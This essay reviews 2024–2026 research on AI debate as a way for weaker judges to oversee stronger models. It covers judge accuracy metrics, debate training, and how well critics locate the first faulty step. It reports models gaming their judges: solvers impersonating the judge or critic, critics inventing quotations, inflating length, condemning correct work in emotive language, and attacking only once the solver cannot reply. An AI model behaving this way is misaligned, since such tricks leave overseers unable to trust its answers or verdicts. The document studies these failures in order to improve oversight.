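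In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind tested debates of this general kind with debaters they had not trained to win. In mathematics and other subjects where the judge saw everything the debaters saw, debate did not reliably beat a judge working alone.

### Critics who may agree with the solver

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let the critic decide whether to agree with the solution and had it explain why. The solver and the critic then wrote rebuttals at the same time, and the judge decided whether the solution was correct. They mainly compared this format with consultancy, in which the solver defended the solution unopposed. They also ran both formats without the later speeches, so the judge read only the solution in consultancy, and the solution and the critic's first comment in debate.

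The paper covers programming and logic puzzles. In June 2026 the same researchers added three collections of competition mathematics in an online post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* The table gives the judges' scores on more than 700 problems for each pair of models. The last number in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Debaters / judge | Debate with rebuttals | Debate without rebuttals | Consultancy | Solution alone |
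|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.690 | 0.709 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.746 | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 |

The scores are macro-F1, and a perfect judge would get 1. For the verdict "correct", precision is the share of accepted solutions that really are correct, and recall is the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts. They combine into

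F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Macro-F1 is the average of this figure and the matching one for the verdict "incorrect".

Debate beat consultancy for the first two pairs, mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. In programming and logic, where debate helped three of five pairs, judges accepted wrong solutions 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones at about the same rate.

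The last column gives weaker support for debate. The gpt-oss judge did as well reading only the solution as it did after a full debate, and the smallest judge did worse with the full debate. Only the first pair gained from having a critic. Consultancy is a weak baseline here because the solver's extra explanations persuade judges to accept wrong answers, as Elasky and colleagues found when they read the weaker models' transcripts.

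Rebuttals made no clear difference for the stronger models. A rebuttal repeats the dispute at the same level of detail instead of breaking the disputed step into smaller ones, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of recursion.

### An objection to the score

A commenter on the post worried that macro-F1 favours debate. Suppose half the solutions are correct and two judges guess at random. A judge who says "correct" half the time scores 0.50, while one who says it 90% of the time scores about 0.40. Consultancy makes judges say "correct" more often, so it could score worse than debate even if its judges were just as good at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.

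Elasky and colleagues answered that accuracy has the opposite fault. Between 55 and 78 per cent of their stronger solvers' answers were correct, so a judge who accepts every answer looks good on accuracy. In one logic setting, such a judge would be 60.8 per cent accurate but score only 0.378 on macro-F1.

They agreed the worry was fair and tested it on one programming pair. A random judge who said "correct" as often as the real one did would score 0.498 in debate and 0.487 in consultancy, a difference of about 0.01, while the real difference was 0.14. They also recalculated the results with Youden's J, which is the share of correct solutions accepted plus the share of wrong ones rejected, minus 1. It is zero for any judge who guesses, however often the guess is "correct". Debate still beat consultancy in all five settings where they had reported a gain, including two in mathematics.

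In mathematics, debate had modestly higher plain accuracy than consultancy. The gain was 2.5 percentage points for the large Qwen pair, 5.0 for gpt-oss, and 1.5 for the small Qwen pair, though this last gain could be due to chance.

The same commenter objected that if the critic is free to agree, the format is more like a grader with an assistant than a debate. Elasky and colleagues agreed that the format was not adversarial and said they planned to train models on both adversarial and non-adversarial formats.

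### Judges who follow the critic

Elasky and colleagues think debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says instead of summarising it. In programming, reviewers found that the gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 82 per cent of correct verdicts under consultancy, but in only 31 per cent once a critic had spoken. The judge in the large Qwen pair did its own checking in 98 per cent.

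These rates are for correct verdicts only, so they don't show how often judges checked before reaching a wrong one. The later post suggests that even the large Qwen judge relied heavily on the critic. Its recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics make their mistakes on harder problems, which probably explains part of that drop. The judge and critic also came from the same model family and may miss the same things. Still, Elasky and colleagues concluded that the judges were probably "just rubber stamping" much of the time, although they were instructed to check both sides.

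A judge who does this is only as reliable as the critic. That is tolerable here because the critic was trying to be right, but debate is supposed to protect the judge even from a debater who isn't.

### Training debaters to win

The original proposal was to train AI systems on debates, and critics may behave differently once they have learned what wins. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of training at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model tries out answers and is rewarded according to another model's verdicts.

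The researchers trained one Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model as both solver and critic. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they left unchanged. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition, and the judge could solve about two-thirds of them itself. It gave eight separate verdicts on each debate. If six accepted the solution, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results, not in this training.

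At its best, the solver trained with a critic got 74.7 per cent of new problems right, compared with 72.6 per cent for one trained without a critic. A third solver, which the researchers rewarded according to the true answers, reached 77.3 per cent. Debate therefore closed about 45 per cent of the gap:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 0.45.

This is a gain of two percentage points, based on four training runs with a critic, three without, and one with the true answers. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87 per cent probability that debate's peak is higher. They admit that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

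They attach more importance to what happened after the peak. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. This is judge hacking, in which the solver wins by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. The solver began writing remarks as if it were the judge or the critic, and by 60 per cent of the way through training almost every solution contained them. The judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, accuracy levelled off and did not fall. This matters in practice because people without the true answers cannot tell when to stop training.

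One transcript shows how little it can take to fool a judge who has no critic. A boss puts letters 1 to 9, in order, on top of a pile during the day, and a secretary types whichever letter is on top. At lunch, letter 8 is done. How many typing orders are possible for the afternoon? The solver answered 2⁷ = 128, one for each set of letters from 1 to 7 that might remain, and assumed that the secretary would always type letter 9 first. But letter 9 may arrive later in the afternoon, or the secretary may have typed it before lunch. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 can go in any of *k* + 1 places or be missing, so the number of orders is

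Σ C(7, *k*) × (*k* + 2) = 704, for *k* from 0 to 7.

The judge accepted 128, even though its own evaluation put letter 9 last and the solver had put it first. The evaluation did not identify this difference as important. A critic that named that one assumption would have given the judge something small to check.

### Why critics needed a word limit

In early experiments without a limit, the critic's comments grew longer and longer, and it won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for long text. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that the solver's accuracy then collapsed. They think the critic has a natural advantage because it replies to a finished solution, while the solver has to prepare for every possible attack.

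Kenton and colleagues therefore tested limits of 50, 100 and 150 words on critiques and deducted points for going over. Accuracy was stable across all three limits, but at 150 words the critic grew more aggressive and occasionally dominated. They consider judge hacking the default result of debate training unless something restrains the players.

The limit did not make critics honest. Early in training they often conceded that a solution was right, but later they rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. They learned to point out steps the solver had skipped, but also to quibble about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe critics that wrote in capitals and insisted that a solution contained a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw".

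Brown-Cohen and Kenton mostly don't mind what the critic says, because they keep only the solver's first answer after training. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty. But they worry that the word limit also stops critics from explaining subtle errors. An unreliable critic is a more direct problem for narrowing. If critics attack sound and unsound solutions with equal confidence, the judge learns nothing from a critic's choice of step until the judge checks that step.

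Another group training debaters on competition mathematics at about the same time saw judge hacking get worse. Their debaters were 30-billion-parameter Qwen models, and the judge was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The solver's accuracy rose during training, but the judge rejected more and more correct solutions because the critic learned to condemn everything in harsh, emotive language. In the four-speech version, the critic first said that the solution appeared correct, then attacked it in the last speech, when the solver could no longer reply. The same tactics also worked on a stronger judge, but took longer to do so.

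That group blamed two features of its rules: the critic earned points only for rejections, and it spoke last. Both were also true of Google DeepMind's main experiment, where the solver could not reply. Kenton and colleagues point instead to the problems, which were so easy that the untrained model had little left to learn, and to the short limit on its reasoning. The two experiments differ in too many ways to say which explanation is right.

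### When another round helped

Kenton and colleagues also let the solver answer the critic. The reply made no difference with the usual judge, so they weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and allowing it fewer than 50 words. The weakened judge did best with a critique and a reply, less well with a critique alone, and worst with neither. A solver trained with the weakened judge, a critique and a reply became almost as accurate as one trained with the usual judge and a critique alone.

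The speeches themselves did not improve. With the weakened judge, critics invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Solvers replied in capital letters. A reply may have helped simply because it contradicted the critic's false claims.

Arcadia Alignment, an AI safety research group, studied extra rounds of debate without training any models. For each question, it had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, more than 50,000 texts at a cost of about $500. A weaker model judged the results with a single word, "yes" or "no", and its degree of confidence. Selecting the solutions that this judge scored highest imitates the pressure of training, because both favour whatever persuades the judge.

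In programming, choosing this way made solutions less accurate. Adding a critic reversed the effect, and adding a reply improved accuracy further. The mathematical questions were proofs in Lean, so a program could check who was right. There the critic helped, but the reply lowered accuracy and made the solver win more often. Letting the solver think longer, using about as many words as a debate, worked better than debating. The main analysis covers only 28 questions across programming, logic puzzles and Lean, so the pattern for proofs could easily change with more questions. A plausible reason for the pattern is that Lean accepts or rejects a proof based on details such as the exact name of a lemma, and a confident defence doesn't help the judge check those.

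Arcadia Alignment found no improvement distinguishable from chance when it selected the most effective critiques as well as the best solutions. However, its critics could not reason privately, and they often wrote down and withdrew several supposed flaws before reaching a real one. By then, the judge had reason to distrust them.

### Real errors and invented ones

Kenton and colleagues printed a few transcripts, chosen to illustrate particular behaviour. In one, a 100-word critique does what narrowing is meant to do. The problem comes down to three positive numbers whose product is 1. Their sum is *E*, and the sum of their reciprocals is 8 − *E*. The task is to make *E*(8 − *E*) as small as possible. The three numbers are the roots of

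*t*³ − *Et*² + (8 − *E*)*t* − 1 = 0.

If a cubic has three real roots, its derivative has real roots too. The solver worked out that the derivative has real roots only if *E* is at least about 3.62, and calculated the minimum there, getting about 15.86. But a derivative can have real roots when the cubic has only one. The critic said that the cubic has only one real root at *E* = 3.62, so the solver had used a value that *E* cannot take.

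The judge could check that claim. At 3.62 the derivative has a repeated root, so the cubic can have three real roots only if all three are equal. Since their product is 1, each would then be 1 and their sum would be 3. That was enough for the judge to reject the solution, even though it tried several times to find the true minimum and failed. The smallest possible *E* is about 3.81, which gives about 15.97.

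Another critic invented an error. The solver had to find every *x* for which three logarithms form a geometric sequence, where each term is the previous one multiplied by a fixed ratio. It set the square of the middle term equal to the product of the other two and found 64 and 1/4. It also checked separately the case where the first term is zero. The critic called this contradictory. The judge went through the algebra, saw that the zero case gives 0, 1 and 2/3, which is not a geometric sequence, and rejected the objection. The critic could have made a better objection to *x* = 1/4, which gives the sequence −2, 0, 0, because some definitions don't allow a ratio of zero. But checking the algebra can't settle which definition to use.

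A third critic asked the judge to look carefully at a derivative in a solution to *x^y* = *y^x*, but didn't say what was wrong with it. The derivative was right, as the solver replied, and the answer didn't depend on it. One version of the critic's instructions encouraged this by telling critics who found no mistake to point to the part that deserved the most attention. A critic required to name a step should therefore also be required to say what is false about it.

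The judge can also reach the right verdict for a wrong reason. Arcadia Alignment printed two critiques of a program that used an incorrect formula for a random walk. In the simplest case where the formula fails, a walker starts at the middle of three points in a row and moves to a neighbouring point at random until it has visited both ends. The first move reaches one end, and getting from there to the other end takes four more moves on average, so the answer is 5, but the formula gives 6. One critic calculated 6 and said the formula was right in this case. The other calculated 4 and said the formula was wrong. The judge gave the program a 59 per cent chance of being right after the first critique and none after the second. The second critic had found a real failure, but its answer was also wrong, and the judge evidently did not check it.

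These examples suggest that judges benefit most when a critic makes a definite claim that the judge can test. No study has counted how often critics make such claims or compared verdicts with and without them.

### Finding the first wrong step

A rule that made critics name the faulty step would work only if they could find it. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) studied this with 237 solutions that three leading models wrote to 79 hard physics questions. The solutions came in numbered steps, and the errors were the models' own. Physicists labelled the first false step in most of the solutions, and two AI models separately labelled all of them in a short debate.

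The physicists and the AI models agreed on whether a solution contained an error in 79.3 per cent of cases. When both named a step, they chose the same one 51.4 per cent of the time, compared with 15.1 per cent expected from guessing. In a pilot, two human annotators also agreed more often on whether there was an error (86 per cent of comparisons) than on its exact position (43 per cent, or 64 per cent if a difference of one step counted as agreement). A debate should therefore not punish a critic for naming a different step from the official one if the step it names is false.

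Yeadon and colleagues then had eight other models look for errors, with and without the correct final answer. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty solutions that a model flagged and the share of sound ones that it passed. A model that guesses scores 0.5. Giving the models the correct answer raised their mean balanced accuracy from 0.637 to 0.796. The share of solutions with a wrong final answer that they flagged rose by 30 percentage points, but they showed no improvement at finding errors in the 24 solutions that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning.

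False answers also had a strong effect. When the researchers presented a solution's own wrong answer as correct, models flagged that solution 66 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer. When the researchers gave a false answer that contradicted a sound solution, flagging rose by 58 points. In 83 per cent of the newly flagged solutions, the model blamed a particular step in the middle of the reasoning, although no step was wrong. So models that believe a conclusion is false will readily find a step to blame. Critics who earn points for rejections also have a reason to do this, and a judge who already doubts the answer may believe them.

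Yeadon and colleagues also tried showing the model one step at a time, with later steps hidden, and counting the solution as faulty if the model objected to any step. This is closer to judging a step by itself, but false alarms build up as solutions get longer, as they do under Ought's weakest-step rule.

Work on mathematics sets models a similar task. *Hard2Verify* (2025) collects solutions to open-ended problems at the frontier of mathematics, and the model has to give the number of the first incorrect step, or −1 if every step is right. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) compares three versions of the task, in which the model sees a student's solution alone, with a reference solution, or with a corrected version of the student's own work. According to the paper's full title, models fail "even when allowed to peek into the solution", but it dates from September 2025, and the best models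 of late 2026 may no longer fail.

These studies test whether other information helps a model find the faulty step. None tests the reverse, whether a judge gives better verdicts after learning where the faulty step is. Two results from Kenton and colleagues come closest. They had a solver write numbered steps with a character limit on each, hoping that a judge without a critic could check them more easily. The solver's peak accuracy fell, and it then hacked the judge more severely than before. They suspect that the format took effort away from the mathematics.

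They also trained critics using the true answers. A critic that only had to classify solutions as right or wrong learned to do so reasonably well. One that had to bring the judge to the right verdict improved slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too erratic to learn from or because they were too hard to change. Being able to recognize a wrong solution is evidently not enough to persuade a judge, but this experiment didn't require the critic to name a step either.

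### A direct test

An experiment could measure the value of narrowing by running debates on the same derivations, with the same debaters and judges, under two sets of rules. Under the first, the critic may raise any objections in any form. Under the second, it must name one step and say what is false about it, and the judge rules on that step alone. The word limit for critiques would be the same under both, so that neither set of rules had the advantage of allowing longer critiques.

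The judge should decide whether the derivation is sound, not whether its final answer is right. Google DeepMind's judge had to rule on the answer instead. Kenton and colleagues point out that a judge who finds a flaw may still have to solve the problem, because a faulty derivation can reach the right answer. This removes much of the advantage of finding one false step.

Two further conditions would help to explain the result. In one, the experimenters would point the judge to a step they know to be false, to measure the most that perfect narrowing could achieve. In the other, they would point to a random step, to test whether judges become suspicious of any step that is named. The material would also have to include sound derivations, in which the critic must still name a step, because otherwise a judge who rejected every derivation would get a perfect score.

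Suppose that the critic names a false step in 80 per cent of faulty derivations, and that the judge rejects 90 per cent of false steps and 10 per cent of true ones. The judge then rejects

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74 per cent

of faulty derivations, and 10 per cent of sound ones. If the derivations get longer and the critic finds a false step only 40 per cent of the time, the first figure falls to 42 per cent even though the judge is as good as before. Recording each part separately would show whether long derivations defeat the critic or the judge.

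Length is hard to vary on its own because longer derivations usually belong to harder problems. The experimenters could write out the same derivations in 10, 30 and 100 steps, but the steps in the longer versions would be easier. They would therefore also need derivations of different lengths whose steps are the same size. If narrowing works, its advantage over free critiques should increase with length, provided critics can still find the error.

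The test would need only about 290 derivations per condition at each length to distinguish 70 per cent correct verdicts from 80 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power. It would need fewer if the analysis compares verdicts on the same derivation. The experimenters could also use the longest derivations to test recursion, with the solver writing only the large steps and expanding whichever one the critic disputes. Arcadia Alignment has said that it is particularly interested in rules that split a problem into simpler sub-claims in this way. The experimenters would have to repeat the comparison after training the debaters, since critics that readily concede before training may hardly ever do so afterwards.
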